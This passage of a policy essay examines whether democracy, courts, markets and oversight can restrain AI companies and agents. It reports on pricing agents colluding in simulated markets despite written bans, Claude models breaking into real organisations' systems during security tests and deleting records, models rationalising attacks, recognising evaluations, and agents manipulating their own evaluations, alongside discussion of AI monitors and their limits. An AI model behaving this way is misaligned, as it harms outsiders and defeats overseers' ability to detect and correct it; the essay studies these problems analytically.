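Taxes are more direct evidence that governments depend on their citizens' work. In fiscal year 2025, individual income taxes supplied about half of American federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and company taxes less than a tenth. Some of the income tax is on investment income, but most federal revenue still comes from people's work. Across the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue.

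A fall in labour's share can affect a government in very different ways. The table uses invented numbers, with a 30 percent tax on wages and a 15 percent tax on profits.

| | Wages | Profits | Tax revenue | Part of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 24 | 75% |
| AI replaces workers but adds little growth | 44 | 66 | 23.1 | 57% |
| AI doubles the economy and total wages stay the same | 60 | 140 | 39 | 46% |

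In the second row, the government is short of money and still gets most of it from workers, so it has reason to worry about their jobs. In the third row, workers earn as much as before and the government has 63 percent more to spend, but all the new revenue comes from profits. The government could afford generous schools and pensions, but it would lose a smaller share of its revenue than before if it neglected the people who use them.

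The warning sign is a rapid fall in labour's share of income while output grows, combined with rising government revenue that depends less and less on wages. A drop in labour's share of several percentage points within one electoral term, outside a recession, would be a reasonable cause for alarm. It would be more serious if a few AI companies supplied most of the new revenue, or if the government cut schools or made voting harder while it had more money to spend.

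In the model that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, wages rise as AI spreads and collapse only later. Workers' pay could therefore be high shortly before governments stopped depending on it, so high wages would not prove that people were safe.

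## Can people hold AI agents to account when the agents know more than they do?

Even if voters can remove a government, they still have to notice when it has done something wrong. This gets harder if the government, or an AI agent working for it, knows far more than they do. But people already delegate to experts who know more than them. A patient cannot tell whether a surgeon is cutting in the right place, shareholders do not follow every deal a chief executive signs, and few voters could draw up a national budget.

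### How people oversee experts

A patient who knows nothing about hip replacements can still judge her surgeon partly by whether she can walk afterwards. Comparing many patients' results reveals more. In the early 1990s, babies died unusually often after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, but no parent could have seen the pattern from a single death. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, noticed it by collecting figures. A public inquiry later estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died there than would have died at a typical unit.

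Rival experts help hold an agent to account when they gain by finding fault. The energy company Enron hid large debts before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts while earning slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, were among the first to question the figures. A second medical opinion is similarly useful if the second doctor gains nothing from the operation.

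Liability gives experts a reason to be careful even when their clients understand nothing. But it relies on the other checks, because a court can penalise a surgeon for leaving a swab inside a patient only after somebody finds it.

If the capability gap grew much larger, judging agents by their visible results would hold up best, at least where results come quickly and people agree on what a good result is. But results are a poor guide to rare disasters. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's decisions go badly wrong less than once in 10,000 times, an overseer would have to watch about 30,000 of them without seeing a failure. There are enough loan decisions to do this, but not enough constitutions. Human rivals and second opinions would lose much of their value, because no human would know enough to compete with an agent or check its advice. People would need AI systems to fill those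 roles, and courts would need them to find and explain faults.

### Why several checks can fail together

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines an extreme case. Its author, Tony Rost, directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the arrangement and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so any remaining failures do not come from hostile aims.

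Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements, and failing any one of them is enough to reject it.

| Requirement | What people need | Result with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons for decisions that citizens can assess | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers and penalties | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | The power to correct the system or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
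| Non-domination | A real ability to contest what it does | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Limits that keep it to problems lower levels of government cannot handle | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | A society that keeps working if the system fails | Fails, but better design might help |

Legitimacy fails if people could not follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores, with warnings about its limits. The program's developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood it if they had seen it.

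Non-domination fails because even a kind ruler dominates people who cannot stop it. Subsidiarity fails partly because a legislature that sees the system handle one problem well has a reason to give it another, which could lead to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A crisis could extend the system's role even faster. Resilience fails because so much would depend on a single system.

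Rost's most useful point is that checks that seem independent can all weaken together if outsiders lose the ability to judge an institution's work. A central bank publishes minutes, its governor answers legislators' questions, and politicians can eventually replace the governor. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask why inflation is above target. But each check depends on someone outside who can judge the bank's work. Legitimacy and non-domination depend on the same ability, so they would weaken too.

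Suppose a government has three checks on an AI system, each of which catches 80 percent of serious mistakes. If the checks are independent, only 0.8 percent of mistakes get past all three. But if the overseers understand only half of what the system does, and no check works on the other half, about 50.4 percent of mistakes get through. A fourth check would reduce this only to 50.1 percent, so adding checks barely helps unless someone running them can understand the other half of the system's work.

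Rost's definition of superintelligence is a weak point in the argument. Rost expects the system's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a system limited to reasoning that people could follow would lose its advantage. But finding an argument can take far more ability than following it. A system might search for arguments in ways that no human understands and still give reasons that humans can check, as mathematicians do when they explain a proof they found by intuition. Rost answers the related objection that the tests guarantee failure by pointing out that central banks largely pass the accountability test. That example shows that the tests are reasonable, but not that a superintelligence must fail them.

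The analysis also covers only one system acting alone. Rost accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another, which would help most with resilience and non-domination.

### Checking with help from AI

The best reply to Rost is that overseers can use AI too, and may not need to know as much as the agent they oversee. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, however long it took to solve. If an AI system proposed a tax reform, a rival system could search for the reform's weakest assumption, and a legislator would then have to judge one disputed forecast instead of the whole plan.

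But checking work is not always easier than doing it. Finding a subtle flaw in a program may take longer than writing the program, which is partly why faster coding has produced so few extra releases. Judging whether an economic plan will still look wise in thirty years may be as hard as devising it.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that developers already typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. The monitor needs to be independent as well as capable. If both agents come from the same company and learned from similar data, the monitor may share the other agent's errors and fail to notice them.

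AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how oversight might deteriorate. It divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. By December the institute had evidence from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Using AI to oversee AI may therefore become less reliable long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

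### Law that people can no longer follow

People can also lose the ability to judge the rules themselves. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt mentions a Brazilian city that passed a law on water meters in 2023 after using ChatGPT to draft it. People could still read that law. Kolt describes three ways in which law written by far more capable systems might become impossible to follow:

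- It could change too fast. If a speed limit changed every second with the traffic, a self-driving car could obey it, but a human driver could not.
- Its reasoning could be unintelligible. People might receive a judgment and have no idea how to avoid the next one.
- It could demand too much, such as precautions against more risks than any person could keep track of.

Kolt argues that rules that constantly adapt to each situation would amount to arbitrary power rather than law, because law has to be general and public.

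Police and tax offices now catch only some offences, but AI could detect and penalise nearly all of them. That may be desirable for catching tax evasion, but it would also prevent people from breaking an unjust law in protest. Someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might be penalised before the court heard the case.

Much of the law is already too hard for ordinary readers, who pay accountants and lawyers to explain it. A good AI adviser could explain it better and more cheaply, so citizens might understand the law better than they do now. But the adviser may not be independent. Kolt expects most legal AI to run on a handful of models, so the systems that draft a statute, apply it and explain it to the defendant could share the same bias.

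An AI system might also help write the rules for its own behaviour. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude, and says they wrote first drafts of some passages. Anthropic's staff invited this help and could reject it, but the power to reject it protects less if they can no longer tell which suggestions favour the model.

Kolt doubts that punishment would be enough to control very capable agents. People might be unable to disable them, and nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would deter them. Agents that regarded the law as binding for its own sake would be safer, but an agent that obeys the law during testing may only be good at passing tests. Corporations, another kind of more-than-human actor, are a discouraging precedent because the law has had mixed success in restraining them and they have helped to write it.

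### Written bans and enforced penalties

Tests of present-day agents offer some evidence on whether rules work better with penalties. *Institutional AI* proposes that agents which behave well individually can drift into collusion when they interact. The same researchers tested this in simulated markets in a second 2026 paper, also titled *Institutional AI*.

In each market, two AI agents ran rival firms that made the same two products. In every round, they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices and output and could keep notes. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm largely left one product to the other.

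In an earlier experiment with the same kind of market, for example, each firm should have made about 47 units of the product it could make more cheaply and 27 of the other under ordinary competition. The agents ended up making about 80 and 5.

*Institutional AI* compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output, warned those that seemed to be dividing the market, and fined them 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit if they continued. It could also suspend a firm for several rounds, and firms that returned to competing could earn relief from their fines.

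| Share of runs with | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference. When both firms used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for all six combinations of models, but the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Because the agents did not obey simply from reading the rules, enforcement had to make collusion unprofitable, as in the earlier formula that links the chance of detection to the size of the fine.

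The monitoring program, which contained no AI, restrained agents far more capable than itself simply by comparing public output figures with fixed limits. The result supports the view that checking can be easier than doing, at least when the important facts are public and the overseer knows what misconduct looks like.

The result is weaker evidence that customers benefited. The program looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, and they acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed measures without competing harder. The score also measures how the firms split production, not what customers paid. In the earlier experiment, the agents that divided the market produced more in total than competing firms would have, which should have lowered prices. Combined profits were 16 percent lower with penalties than with no rules, but the fines may explain part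 of the difference.

The failure of the written ban also does not show that agents trained to obey the law would ignore it, because a sentence in an agent's instructions is a much weaker measure than the training that O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

In research where AI agents choose prices directly, how far prices rise above the competitive level depends on the number and type of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that placed a high value on future profits set prices about 22 percent above that level. The gap was 36 percent with three agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Prices also stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced an older kind of pricing program, because the two could not settle into a pattern.

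Those findings suggest that using a variety of agents is a useful safeguard, but only if the agents actually differ. In the *Institutional AI* markets, pairing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. A regulator who hired one company's AI to watch another's might therefore get less independent oversight than expected.

Pricing agents' behavior also depends on how they are set up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices ranged from near-monopoly to competitive levels, depending on what information the agents received and in what form. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices, and agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected rivals to retaliate. A company's pricing agent could therefore pass a regulator's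 test and then start colluding after a slight change, without anyone intending it.

### The break-ins of 2026

The market experiments took place in closed simulations, and Anthropic's security tests were meant to be closed too. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company later found a fourth case and disclosed it in September.

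In all four cases, the model was doing an exercise to find secret data on a fictional target's computer. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library for programmers, and 15 systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. A third stopped its attack when it identified its environment as real.

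Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been too ready to believe this. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the target was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond finishing the exercise.

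The models therefore behaved more like careless contractors than conspirators. Carelessness is easier to investigate because the evidence stays in the records. But someone has to search those records, and Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 of them, missed the fourth case. Its tests before release had also not shown that the models might behave this badly.

A second search covered 481 million records, which would take one person about 4,000 working years to read at a minute each. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. No human team could have done this alone. Overseers can use AI to make up for their own limits, as they did here, but they then come to depend on it. In this search, they relied on a Claude model to look for misconduct by other Claude models. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors caught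 this behaviour reliably, but another kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

A separate incident suggests the problem was not confined to one faulty set-up. In July, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

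Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 did this more than other models, but models from other companies behaved similarly. An agent's own explanation is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it did.

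Most of the evidence about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. In an earlier outside review, METR saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, readers have less reason to trust a review that the company could have blocked.

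### Agents that suspect a test

Another problem with pre-release audits is that a model may recognise them. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its aims and conduct, in 96 percent of cases.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, for which Anthropic examined signals inside the model during the company's own tests. In 43 percent of the tests, the signals linked awareness of being tested to a definite choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company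 can tell how far to discount a good result.

Regulators faced a deliberate version of this problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one model emitted at least 15 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The Claude results show no comparable plan to cheat, but the remedy is similar, because people can learn more about an agent from its ordinary work than from a test it may recognise.

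Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take it seriously even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may believe it is being watched. This also makes it difficult to settle whether training can produce agents that obey the law when nobody is watching.

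### What a clean record would prove

Today's agents can cause real harm while pursuing an ordinary task, and they respond to penalties more reliably than to written bans. People can still investigate them, because the agents leave records that experts can understand. None of this research involved an agent whose conduct its overseers could not understand. In the simulated markets, the agents had no way to influence the program that fined them. Real agents may have more opportunities to influence their oversight, as OpenAI's did in July when they organised to manipulate their own evaluations.

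The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is reassuring mainly because investigators had a good chance of finding any. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an agent is hiding misconduct. If investigators would catch nine out of ten such agents, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If the agent is so capable that they would catch only one in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 18 percent. People would therefore learn much less from a superintelligence's clean record, even an honest one's.

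Rost suggests limiting AI agents' authority to areas where people can judge the results. An agent could then design a drug for doctors to test in a trial, but could not rewrite a constitution because it forecast that the change would be beneficial. People would sometimes reject good advice because they could not distinguish it from bad advice in time. Supporters of handing authority to AI would consider that too great a loss, but they would need some other way to discover that the AI was wrong.

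## Have democracy, markets and contracts restrained AI companies and governments so far?

In 2025 and 2026, courts, voters, legislators and customers had to deal with AI companies and with governments that wanted to use the companies' products. These disputes are more direct evidence of how institutions will cope with AI than simulated markets and old treaties are. Several are still going on, but they already show what each institution could do and how long it took.

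### The contract with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

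In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
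|---|---|
| 9 January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public on Anthropic's behalf |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk |
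| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a related designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2-1 for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Congress created the supply-chain designation at issue in California to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by an adversary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that no American company had ever received such a penalty. Hegseth went well beyond military systems and barred every company that does business with the armed forces from doing any business with Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic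 in alarm.

The government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, an under secretary emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

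### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box", a system whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. The government's only remaining justification was that it did not trust Anthropic, and officials had blamed this largely on the company's statements to the press. MeriTalk notes that the department can still choose another supplier by lawful means under Lin's ruling.

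The Washington case concerns a separate designation under a 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk. The court was already cautious in April, when it weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

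The judges had disagreed at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried about the model's unpredictability and that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach".

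The central question is how far an AI model's opacity can justify government action against its supplier. Lin thought it could not justify singling out Anthropic, because rival models are just as opaque. If opacity and a loss of trust are enough, as Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing, a government could exclude any AI supplier it falls out with, because no supplier can prove that its model contains nothing hidden. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also calls the decision troubling in its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

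As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's order blocks the much wider ban.

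### What a contract with a state can do

Lin distinguished between the government's power as a customer and its power as a sovereign. As a customer, Hegseth could have ended the contract, but a customer cannot order other businesses to stop buying from a supplier. He was using the power of the state when he told thousands of private companies to avoid Anthropic.

That power makes it more expensive for a company to insist on its terms. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures could have cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Refusing the new term therefore risked at least twenty times the agreement's annual revenue. Few companies could take that risk, especially if they were unsure a court would step in.

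The contract was a weak restraint even before the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits and could not see how the department used Claude. If officials had broken the terms, the company might never have known. Competition weakened the limits further. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

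The government's supporters have a reasonable argument about democracy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the armed forces cannot be sure they can rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. This argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not justify ordering other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

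A statute would probably be a better safeguard than a supplier's terms. A government's promise to use AI only lawfully restrains it no further than the law does, and Amodei argued that existing law does not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. If Congress banned such surveillance, officials could not escape the ban by changing supplier.

The courts acted fairly quickly by their own standards. Lin suspended the measures 27 days after Trump announced them. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and Lin did not give her final ruling until exactly six months later. Without the earlier order, the phase-out would have been over by the time she ruled. But the Pentagon's technology chief said at the time that the ban stood regardless, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. That was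 partly true, since her order did not cover the second designation. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed its position in June.

The courts stopped the government, at least for now, from using its power over other companies to punish Anthropic. They did not preserve the two limits, because no court can make the Pentagon keep buying from a company whose terms it rejects. The courts' inability to preserve the limits is the more worrying result for anyone who regards heads of government as a leading source of risk.

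### Money and votes in the midterms

Voters can restrain AI companies by electing people who will regulate them, but the companies can spend money to prevent this. Leading the Future, the largest campaign group in the November 2026 congressional elections, drew much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. It is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the industry aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, opposes this effort.

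Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the two networks' spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of that (42 percent) supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill as a New York state legislator. Bores lost in June.

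The industry was more cautious in the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million left. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. If so, voters could not easily find out who paid for the advertisements.

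AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the Republicans they backed also lost. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

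The results suggest that money could not protect the industry from a national swing, which is reassuring. Money may have more influence in a primary, where far fewer people vote. A legislator considering an AI bill in 2027 might pay more attention to Bores's defeat than to the November results. Bores disagrees, and told The Intercept that the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

### Bills, promises and postponed duties

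By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how far they go:

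- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

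Any bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority may be more receptive to them, but President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

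Even if a law passes, it may take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be January 2029 if Congress passed it in July 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a target of March 2028, ten months earlier, for an automated AI researcher.

The White House was faster because it asked companies for promises instead of passing a law. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to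 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will presumably pay the auditors, as Enron paid Arthur Andersen, and will hire them before the minimum standards, due by 31 January, are settled.

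Going from signature to auditors in three months is quick for any government. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Binding commitments would matter more than another round of promises, because a voluntary scheme does least to restrain the companies most determined to ignore it.

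The European Union already has a binding AI law but has postponed part of it. The AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

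The EU had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies use to show they comply with the Act were late. Enforcing the duties without those standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. The EU moved faster on other matters. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, effective December 2026.

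AI progressed much faster than these laws. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by people. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. That increase took 13 months, less than the 16 months by which the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI.

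Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that institutions have to keep up with how people use AI, not with benchmark scores. Most employers did not start hiring through AI agents in those 13 months. This argument is a good defence of a slow law on hiring software, but a weaker one of slow rules for AI development, because the companies adopt their own tools quickly. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in March, and 46 percent of those in October. Over almost the same months, the Anthropic case went from a first lawsuit to a request for rehearing.

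### Damages and bankruptcy

Liability's largest success against an AI company so far is a settlement over pirated books. Anthropic began downloading pirated copies in 2021, authors sued in August 2024, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books.

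That penalty is large compared with the price of buying the books. The judge had ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought. If a book costs $30, half a million would have cost $15 million, so the company paid about a hundred times what it saved. By the earlier formula, a penalty that large would deter piracy even if courts caught only about one case in a hundred.

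But buying and scanning books also takes time, and in a race between AI companies a few months may be worth more than the $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement was less than 2 percent of the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share offering, and it came after models trained partly on the books had made the company valuable. It compensates many authors and gives other companies a reason to buy books, but it did little to slow Anthropic.

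Liability may have hit Character.AI much harder. Starting in October 2024, parents sued the company over the deaths of minors who had used its companion chatbots. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) reports both the lawsuits and the bankruptcy. The timing does not show that the suits caused the bankruptcy, since companies fail for many reasons.

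Bankruptcy also limits what liability can achieve. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. People still owed damages usually have to share what is left with other creditors. The company had already lost much of its value, since Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license its technology and hired back its founders. Hadfield and Koh expect the same problem with AI agents that hold few assets, but here it was a company that had too little left to pay.

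The service will continue. When Character.AI announced the auction, it said that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. This suggests that public officials can react quickly when a harm is easy to understand and a court is already handling the case.

### Shareholders as a check

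Anthropic's flotation on 19 November also gave public investors some power over the company. The shares sold at $83, closed their first day 17 percent higher, fell below the offer price within a week, and stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December, according to Fortune. These movements could reflect expectations about profit, interest rates or the next model, and two weeks of trading is too short to show whether investors will press the company on safety.

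The little evidence there is on investors suggests that they may discourage AI companies from resisting the government. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic told the court that investors had raised concerns like those of its worried customers. An investor who wants a safe return has a reason to prefer a company that gives the government what it asks for. Investors might also object to unsafe products if they expected to lose money from lawsuits or a ban, but someone else would have to bring the lawsuits or impose the ban.

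Disclosure is a more reliable benefit. A listed company must publish information that matters to investors, and people can sue if it misleads them. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's stock market filing how much of its code Claude writes. Such information helps regulators and rivals as well as shareholders.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so. For a listed company, that stake is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by the company's AI cannot sue under this rule unless they own that many shares.

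### Competition law against a slowdown

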